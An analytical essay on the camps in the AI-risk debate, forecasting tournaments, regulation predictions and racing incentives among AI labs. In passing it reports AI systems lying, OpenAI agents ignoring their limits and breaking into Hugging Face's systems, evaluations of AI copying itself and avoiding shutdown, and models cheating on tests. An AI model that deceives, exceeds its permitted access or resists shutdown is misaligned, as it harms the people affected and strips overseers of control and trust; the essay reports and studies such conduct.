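One camp expects people to lose control of AI if development continues. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this most starkly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, points to behavior people can already see. "We're catching our AIs lying," he told the New York Times in an interview quoted by Prospect magazine.

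Another camp expects stagnation or tyranny if governments restrict AI. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths. Peter Thiel has argued that fear of AI and other dangers could lead people to accept a totalitarian world government. Both men invest in AI companies.

A third camp thinks that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm AI is doing now. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors warned against "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and pointed to exploited workers and stolen data. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the field's name has been a marketing term since researchers coined it in the 1950s. Butterick (2026) calls science-fiction disaster scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" in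 *Big AI to humanity* and says they don't lead to realistic policy. But Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, also thinks failed alignment is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a malignant machine is, so he doesn't fully belong to any camp.

The remaining camp expects slow, manageable change. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and adds that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but its effects to be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change". They fear that people who expect superintelligence to sweep everything aside will neglect reforming institutions, and that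 people who defend existing institutions will block improvements such as self-driving cars, which the paper describes as safer than human drivers.

Most of these predictions have no deadline or depend on a comparison nobody can make. An exception is the claim that talk of existential risk diverts attention from present harms. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. That counts against the claim as it applies to the public. But legislators and journalists have limited time, and the experiments didn't test whether discussing extinction takes up time they would otherwise spend on something else.

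### The tournament of 2022

Before ChatGPT came out, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded what worried and unworried people expected. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. About half were experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear war. The rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The table gives the median forecasts of the AI experts and the superforecasters.

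| AI causes by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Participants worked in teams and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody could check the long-range answers for decades. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Participants who commented on the announcement offered more practical explanations, such as slow comment threads and too many questions.

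The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement takes AI risk very seriously. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the most interested in catastrophe.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, and one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. An institute staff member thought this affected the tournament less, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had a view. But nobody tested how much the tournament participants' answers would have changed.

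The groups disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent catastrophes, both gave AI the largest share.

### How have the short-range forecasts scored?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions settled so far. Four of the 38 concerned AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

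| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off, expecting the Olympiad gold in 2035 while the experts expected it in 2030. Unlike political scientists, who overestimated attacks on American democracy, these experts underestimated how fast the technology they feared would improve. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

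Across all 38 questions, the experts (each judged on their own field) and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

The institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and how dangerous they thought AI was, so the superforecasters' failure on AI doesn't justify more trust in the experts' warnings. But there were only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, so the institute could have missed a modest link. Accuracy over a few years may also be a poor guide to accuracy over decades. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at long-range forecasts of which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at forecasts of which borders would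 change.

### Did the two sides misunderstand each other?

After the tournament, some critics thought the superforecasters hadn't understood the case for worry. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the unworried participants were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical unworried participant spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried one spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant joined a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views.

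The unworried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians had begun to take the danger seriously, not because of anything the other side said.

At the end of their study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for each side's three best arguments, and the two groups' answers mostly matched. Both groups knew that the unworried side doubted long theoretical arguments and thought killing everyone would be very hard. Both also knew that the worried side thought alignment was an unsolved problem and that competition would make labs careless. The researchers concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

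Each group's summary of the other's arguments had gaps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the unworried group's summary left out the worried group's argument that survival would also require many things to go right. The worried group's summary omitted the unworried group's view that 2100 is too soon to expect AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. The researchers didn't ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them, and some volunteered that it hadn't. It is also easier to list an argument than to appreciate why others find it convincing.

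The sample was small, and the organizers had picked people who were good at collaborating. The unworried group didn't come from the other camps in the public debate. Many of its members were worried by ordinary standards, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### What would change their minds?

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 events that might shift opinions by 2030. For each of the 33 most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and how dangerous they would think AI was if it happened.

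The rules of probability limit how much people can expect their estimates to change. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these average 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). If she expected a different average, she should already have changed her estimate to match it. By the same rule, a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or more.

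One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical worried person and a typical unworried one from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Finding these abilities would make the unworried more concerned, since they wanted real demonstrations rather than theory, while the worried would be reassured if years of progress passed without the danger appearing.

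Otherwise the groups were mostly waiting for different evidence. The worried group's best questions were about progress in alignment research, and the unworried group's were about new lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Each group also said it would learn a lot if its own peers changed their minds. That can be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably seen new evidence, but it also means everyone in a group can end up waiting for someone else in it to change their mind first.

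OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. This was a real demonstration of the sort the unworried group had asked for, although breaking into a company is not the same as surviving and spreading without human help. Researchers could usefully ask the 11 unworried participants whether the incident changed their views.

### Who forecast AI progress well in 2025?

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made about AI in 2025. Most of the forecasters were in or close to the worried camp. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

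| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
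| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on research and mathematics, a little too high on software and too low on hacking. Their largest error was underestimating revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that with the correct figure they would still have predicted at most $19 billion. OpenAI rates the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the forecasters gave only a 30% chance that it would raise this rating from "medium" to "high". It did, though the rating is the company's own judgment and not an outside measurement.

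This is a good record, but no other camp answered the same questions, so it can't show that the worried camp forecasts better. The nearest comparison is within the group, where people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

The camp that expects slow change has a mixed record. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which suggests that businesses are adopting AI faster than *AI as Normal Technology* might have led readers to expect. But Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced when given open-ended research questions. Kapoor's team sees a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks whose results are not. Most of the tests in the table have easily checked results, so both camps can point to evidence from the same year.

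*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces monthly surveys of AI experts, economists, superforecasters and the public, which may allow fairer comparisons. According to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, the panel's experts gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform people at software engineering and find major medical treatments on its own. They considered slower progress more likely, but still expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4%.

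In August and September 2025, the panel's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI's agents settled the question a year later by solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The panel's eighth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, repeated, for the first time, a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Asking the same people again will show whether experts revise their views of AI's effects when its abilities surprise them.

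### Why isn't it enough to be right about capabilities?

In the 2023 study, the worried group gave an 88% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, and the unworried group gave 90%. But their forecasts of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. Because both groups expected such an AI, its arrival would do almost nothing to settle their disagreement about catastrophe.

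A survey after the 2022 tournament found much the same. When superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. Part of the original gap therefore came from disagreement about how soon AI would become powerful, but the experts' estimate was still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

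That difference comes from later steps in the argument. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group also expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the unworried group expected this by 2450. The groups were closer on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The worried group put it at 40% and the unworried group at 30%.

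Forecasts of test scores are relevant to only one of these steps, timing. Failures in the real world are more relevant, but each side can interpret them as support for its own view. After the Hugging Face break-in, a worried person can point out that the agents ignored their limits, while an unworried person can point out that people noticed and OpenAI paused some of its work. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence for either side, because a large risk may begin only when AI becomes more capable.

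The same gap weakens the other camps' arguments. Fast-growing revenue shows that people find AI useful, but not that a law requiring safety tests would cause stagnation, let alone tyranny. Similarly, a critic can be right about every present harm she lists and still be wrong to dismiss extinction as a fantasy.

### What did people predict about regulation?

Predictions about a law should be easier to test if the law takes effect, because legislatures act on known dates. SB 1047, a bill passed by California's legislature, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have exposed developers to lawsuits if their carelessness caused a disaster. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in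 September 2024, so nobody can test OpenAI's prediction.

A milder law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Industry groups had warned that it would burden companies and add to a patchwork of state rules. So far there is no sign of an exodus. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, have released more powerful models, and filed in June to go public. But fines under SB 53 are capped at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for such companies, so the fact that they stayed is weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have done.

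Supporters of SB 1047 made predictions too. More than 100 current and former employees of AI labs wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They seem right about what the models can do, given OpenAI's own rating of the danger and its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. But since the veto, no publicly known failure of the kind the bill covered seems to have caused the harm it was meant to prevent, which was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. That doesn't make the supporters wrong, since "may soon" has no deadline, but anyone who expected such a disaster by 2026 was mistaken.

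More than 150 executives from companies including Siemens and Renault warned in June 2023 that the EU's draft AI Act would damage competitiveness, push innovative companies abroad and drive investors away. A month earlier, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply, but within days he said it had no plans to leave, and it stayed. Mistral, the best-known European developer, raised €1.7 billion in 2025. Some evidence does support the warnings. Meta held back some of its models from Europe in 2024 and blamed regulation, though its main complaint was about privacy law.

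Europe was behind the United States in AI before the act existed, so its position today can't show what the act did. The full law can't be tested yet either, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Opponents can cite the delay as an admission that the rules were too heavy, and supporters as proof that lobbying works.

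Some people worried about AI were too hopeful about regulation. One participant in the 2023 study lowered their forecast of catastrophe from 21% to 18%, partly because they thought it somewhat likely that the EU and the United States would both adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. The EU passed its AI Act the following year, but Congress still hasn't passed a general law on the safety of the most powerful models.

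### Do the camps describe each other fairly?

No published study seems to have tested whether the four camps describe each other's views and motives accurately. The 2023 project comes closest, but it covered only two groups and looked at their arguments rather than their motives. Karger and colleagues report that, in the tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range risk forecasts. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review, most of whom were worried, also expected the public to become more concerned about technology than it did. Both results suggest that worried people overestimate how widely others share their worry, though they measure quite different things.

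Claims about rivals' motives are common. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that some people who call for AI regulation are "bootleggers" who stand to profit from it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking, though its author admits to sharing the wish. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, writes that the left has convinced itself AI is "something to hate, to mock, and to ignore". None of these pieces offers a survey of the people it describes. Partisans sometimes ignore their rivals' views altogether. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) complained that the factions mostly "tout their viewpoints without acknowledging alternatives".

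Descriptions of a rival's views are easier to check, because the rival has usually published them. Kapoor and colleagues say that people who expect superintelligence to transform society often ignore the organizational and regulatory obstacles. They link to Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example, which predicts that AI will compress decades of progress in biology into a few years. But Amodei discusses obstacles at length, including slow experiments, clinical trials and human institutions. He differs from Kapoor and colleagues in expecting AI to get past many of them faster.

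## Is fear of a less careful rival a good reason to build AI?

Labs that warn about AI often defend building it by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful people to lead than a less careful rival. Sam Altman reasoned this way about Google in 2015, and Anthropic now makes the fullest version of the case. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the company's strategy "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses to train its models. If powerful AI will arrive regardless, they would rather have safety-focused labs build the most advanced models than leave that to developers who care less about safety. They concede that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure.

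Part of the case for building advanced AI doesn't depend on beating a rival. Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models. Safety researchers therefore need models that few organizations can afford to train. Sales pay for that research and, according to Askell and colleagues, give Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic similarly argues that the political systems of the countries where people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it.

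In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how a lab can influence its competitors. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's word, but one example is public. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy on managing catastrophic risks from its models, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research group GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. The British government was also pressing companies for safety policies at the time, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only influence on them.

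### A test for new entrants

Suppose a rival will lead unless a new lab enters the race. Let *p* be the chance that the entrant ends up leading instead, *g* the amount by which the rival is riskier, and *d* the risk that a faster race adds for everyone, whoever wins. If the risk of catastrophe without the entrant is *r*, the risk with it is:

*p*(*r* − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*r* + *d* = *r* − *pg* + *d*

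So entering lowers the risk only if *pg* is greater than *d*. The table uses invented numbers.

| | *p* | *g* | *d* | Effect of entering on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founders' estimate | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 | Falls by 0.02 |
| The rival is half as bad as they think | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Rises by 0.005 |
| They are half as likely to lead | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.03 | Rises by 0.005 |
| The race adds twice as much risk | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.06 | Rises by 0.01 |

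A single twofold error can reverse the answer, and so can two smaller ones. If the founders overestimate both *p* and *g* by 30%, the true value of *pg* is just under 0.03. They will probably err in that direction, since founders tend to be optimistic about winning and people tend to judge rivals harshly.

The test leaves out a lot. A lab that never leads may still lower the risk by publishing safety research or raising standards, which would add to the left side of the comparison. But *g* may shrink after the lab enters, because the lab will face the same commercial pressure as its rival. OpenAI's founders seem to have overlooked this. The entrant may also overtake another careful lab instead of the reckless one. The test also leaves out AI's benefits and whatever else the founders could have done with their time, such as campaigning for regulation.

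Nobody has measured *d*, but it probably isn't zero. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". Even a lab that doesn't release its model can have this effect. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, but OpenAI reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT that November after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

Amodei's case for slowing down suggests that *d* could be large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lab that brings those abilities forward by a few months uses up valuable time. His partial answer is that extra time was less useful in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. This is a better defense of founding Anthropic than of leading the race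 in 2026.

### What if each lab says the other is worse?

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published numbers for how much riskier each considers the other. Suppose each claimed that the other's leadership would raise the chance of catastrophe by 0.20. Let *t* be the true amount by which OpenAI is riskier, which is negative if Anthropic is riskier. Anthropic's claim is then wrong by |0.20 − *t*| and OpenAI's by |0.20 + *t*|.

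If the labs are equally risky, both claims are wrong by 0.20. If *t* is 0.20, Anthropic is exactly right and OpenAI is wrong by 0.40. The two errors add up to 0.40 for any *t* between −0.20 and 0.20, and to more outside that range, so the average error is always at least 0.20. An outsider can know this without examining either lab, but she can't tell from it which one is mistaken. At most one lab can truthfully cite the other's greater risk as a reason to build.

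The labs could reply that they mean different things by "safe". Anthropic might mean that OpenAI is more likely to lose control of an AI system, while OpenAI might mean that Anthropic is more likely to keep the technology in a few hands. Both could be right, because the calculation applies only to claims about the same harm. But then each lab would lower one risk and raise another by leading, and it would have to explain why the risk it lowers matters more.

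The entry test compares a lab with whoever would lead in its absence. For Anthropic, that is more likely to be OpenAI or Google than xAI, so the large gap that independent tests show between Anthropic and xAI is less relevant. The measured differences between Anthropic and OpenAI are small and uncertain, so on current evidence, fear of OpenAI is a weak reason for Anthropic to lead.

### Does racing make rivals careless?

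The entry test treats a rival's carelessness as a fixed trait, but the race may cause some of it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of this in 2016, in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the model's rules. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, but a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

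Armstrong and his co-authors also gave the teams a level of enmity, *e*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, so at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2, and can then expect to get about *s* − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is better whenever *s* is greater than 0.2/*e*, so 0.2/*e* is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake it.

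| Second team's enmity | Most safety the leader can afford | Lowest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this model, a team that exaggerates how bad its rival's victory would be can force even a careful leader to take fewer precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger can also increase when there are more teams or when teams know more about everyone's capabilities.

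*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race that continues no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. The catastrophe would also hit a lab that held back, so fear of it gives the lab little reason to wait unless waiting changes what its rivals do. These results come from models that assume coming first brings a large prize. They show how fear of a rival could cause harm but don't measure how much it has caused.

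Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several groups can take a step that affects everyone, the group that most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it. Suppose founding another lab would raise the risk, and each of ten groups has an independent 10% chance of concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Founders who know each other and read the same essays won't err independently, so the true figure could be lower. Still, a group about to found a lab should ask why others who understood the danger decided not to.

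In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) doubts that AI labs are in a true race. Labs can race even when speed isn't in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If a horse is full of soldiers, a city has no reason to want it, even if its enemy is pulling one in too.

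Her distinction matters because people use the race to justify putting others at risk and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Both arguments hold only if the incentives reward speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the view that racing is worthwhile whatever the other side does. It argues that racing raises several risks, that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

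Grace's argument works better for humanity or a country than for a company, because a lab can gain revenue and a higher share price by moving fast, years before anyone finds out whether its AI is dangerous. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

### Would stepping back leave the field to the reckless?

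Anthropic's main reply to its critics is that a careful lab can't protect anyone by dropping out. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the newest models. Amodei adds that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian governments.

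Another reply is that many of the people pushing AI forward don't fear a catastrophe, so they wouldn't follow an example of restraint. If several well-funded labs are already racing, one more may hardly change the pace. If *d* is 0.002 instead of 0.03, a lab with a 25% chance of leading would need to be safer than its rival by only 0.008. This is a good argument for a small lab that stays near the frontier, but the leader can't use it as easily because it sets the pace that others try to match.

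Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and that the company could encourage better practices from second place. Amodei agrees that it could do so to some extent, though less powerfully. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Whatever they said, Anthropic no longer holds back in that way.

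A company can also slow down without dropping out. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), and it didn't wait for its rivals to do the same. A month later, Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

This counts a little against the claim that no lab can slow down alone without serious losses, but OpenAI gave up little by pausing, since it launched GPT-6 Astra within a month. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, also reports that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A longer pause by a lab with computing power to spare would be a better test.

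### How should a listener adjust a lab's warning?

Suppose a lab says there is a 60% chance that its competitor will release a dangerous model without testing it properly. A listener should first ask the lab to name a specific event and a deadline, such as the competitor releasing its next model by June 30, 2027, without publishing a safety assessment. She should then base her first estimate on the competitor's record rather than the lab's 60%. If the competitor released two of its last ten models without publishing a safety assessment, that estimate is 20%.

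How much she should change her 20% estimate depends on who makes the accusation. A lab that profits from the accusation might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, hearing it from the lab should raise her estimate only to 27%. An employee of the competitor, who could lose his job, might make it 50% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Hearing it from him should raise her estimate to 56%. These numbers are invented too, but the speaker's interest matters in much the same way with other plausible numbers.

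She can check for own-side bias by asking whether she would give her favorite lab the same probability if it had the same record and commercial pressures. If not, she should be able to name a relevant difference between the labs. Where outsiders have run the same test on both labs' models, the results deserve more weight than either lab's opinion.

Little's correction for pessimism can't simply be applied to AI labs' warnings about one another, because it depends on who made the forecasts and what they were about. Little worked it out for American political scientists, who were not competitors selling products, and nobody knows how often the labs' warnings come true.

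The errors could also be underestimates. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI's progress, so lowering their forecasts would have made them worse. To work out a correction for AI, someone would need to collect dozens of dated forecasts by labs about their rivals and score them separately from forecasts about the technology. Until then, a listener can halve a claimed gap between two labs to see whether her decision changes, but the halved figure isn't an estimate of the true gap.

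### Can outsiders inside the labs help?

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR in October. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it couldn't veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. The terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

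There are reasons to expect this to help. In its second review of Anthropic, METR no longer had to rely on the company's internal report alone, so it could check more for itself. It also now works with both companies, so it could apply one standard to both, which neither company can credibly do. But confidentiality rules may stop it from publishing a direct comparison.

Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but their record is mixed. The Federal Reserve has acknowledged that its supervisors found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but didn't do enough to get them fixed. Those supervisors had legal powers, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

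Anthropic's written policy also gives the company some control over when outsiders review its risk reports. The policy requires a review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. Anthropic decides which models are highly capable, though a trust that helps govern the company can ask for a review at any time. The policy sensibly bars reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic.

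### Could rivals agree on forecasts?

Rivals could also settle some of their disagreements by writing down forecasts together and agreeing on how to score them. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic might each predict how often the other's next model will cheat on a test that both accept. The leading labs don't seem to have published any such forecasts about one another.

The best-known bet of this kind didn't settle much. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected shortages, and the economist Julian Simon, who didn't, bet on the prices of five metals ten years later. Ehrlich lost and paid, but neither man changed his broader view, and later analyses found that Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods. Similarly, researchers on the 2023 AI risk project expected even one of their best questions to narrow the gap between the worried and unworried groups only a little. The result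 of a single bet is mostly luck, so labs would need many questions, chosen before either side knew the answers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The July 2026 version of the policy instead has three commitments that depend on rivals.

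| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
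| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under the policy, Anthropic may also pause in other situations. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change, notes that earlier versions also let Anthropic drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI thinks it is better to admit this than to keep promises the company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, the influence Amodei describes will have lowered standards.

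In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

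OpenAI's condition lets it do less when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's second commitment makes it do more when all its rivals are careful. Anthropic's version is better designed to stop a race, because it rewards rivals for caution, but its condition will be hard to meet. If Anthropic had four such competitors and an independent 80% chance of finding strong evidence that each was careful, it would find that evidence for all four only 41% of the time. If distrust lowered the 80% to 60%, the figure would fall to 13%.

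An older promise, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, has the same weakness. The company said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But a lab that thinks all its rivals are careless will never find one that qualifies.

Labs could reduce this problem by letting an outside body decide whether a rival has met the condition. A law binding all labs would go further, because no lab would have to judge its rivals before being careful itself. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September plan. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult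 and will need the government's support.
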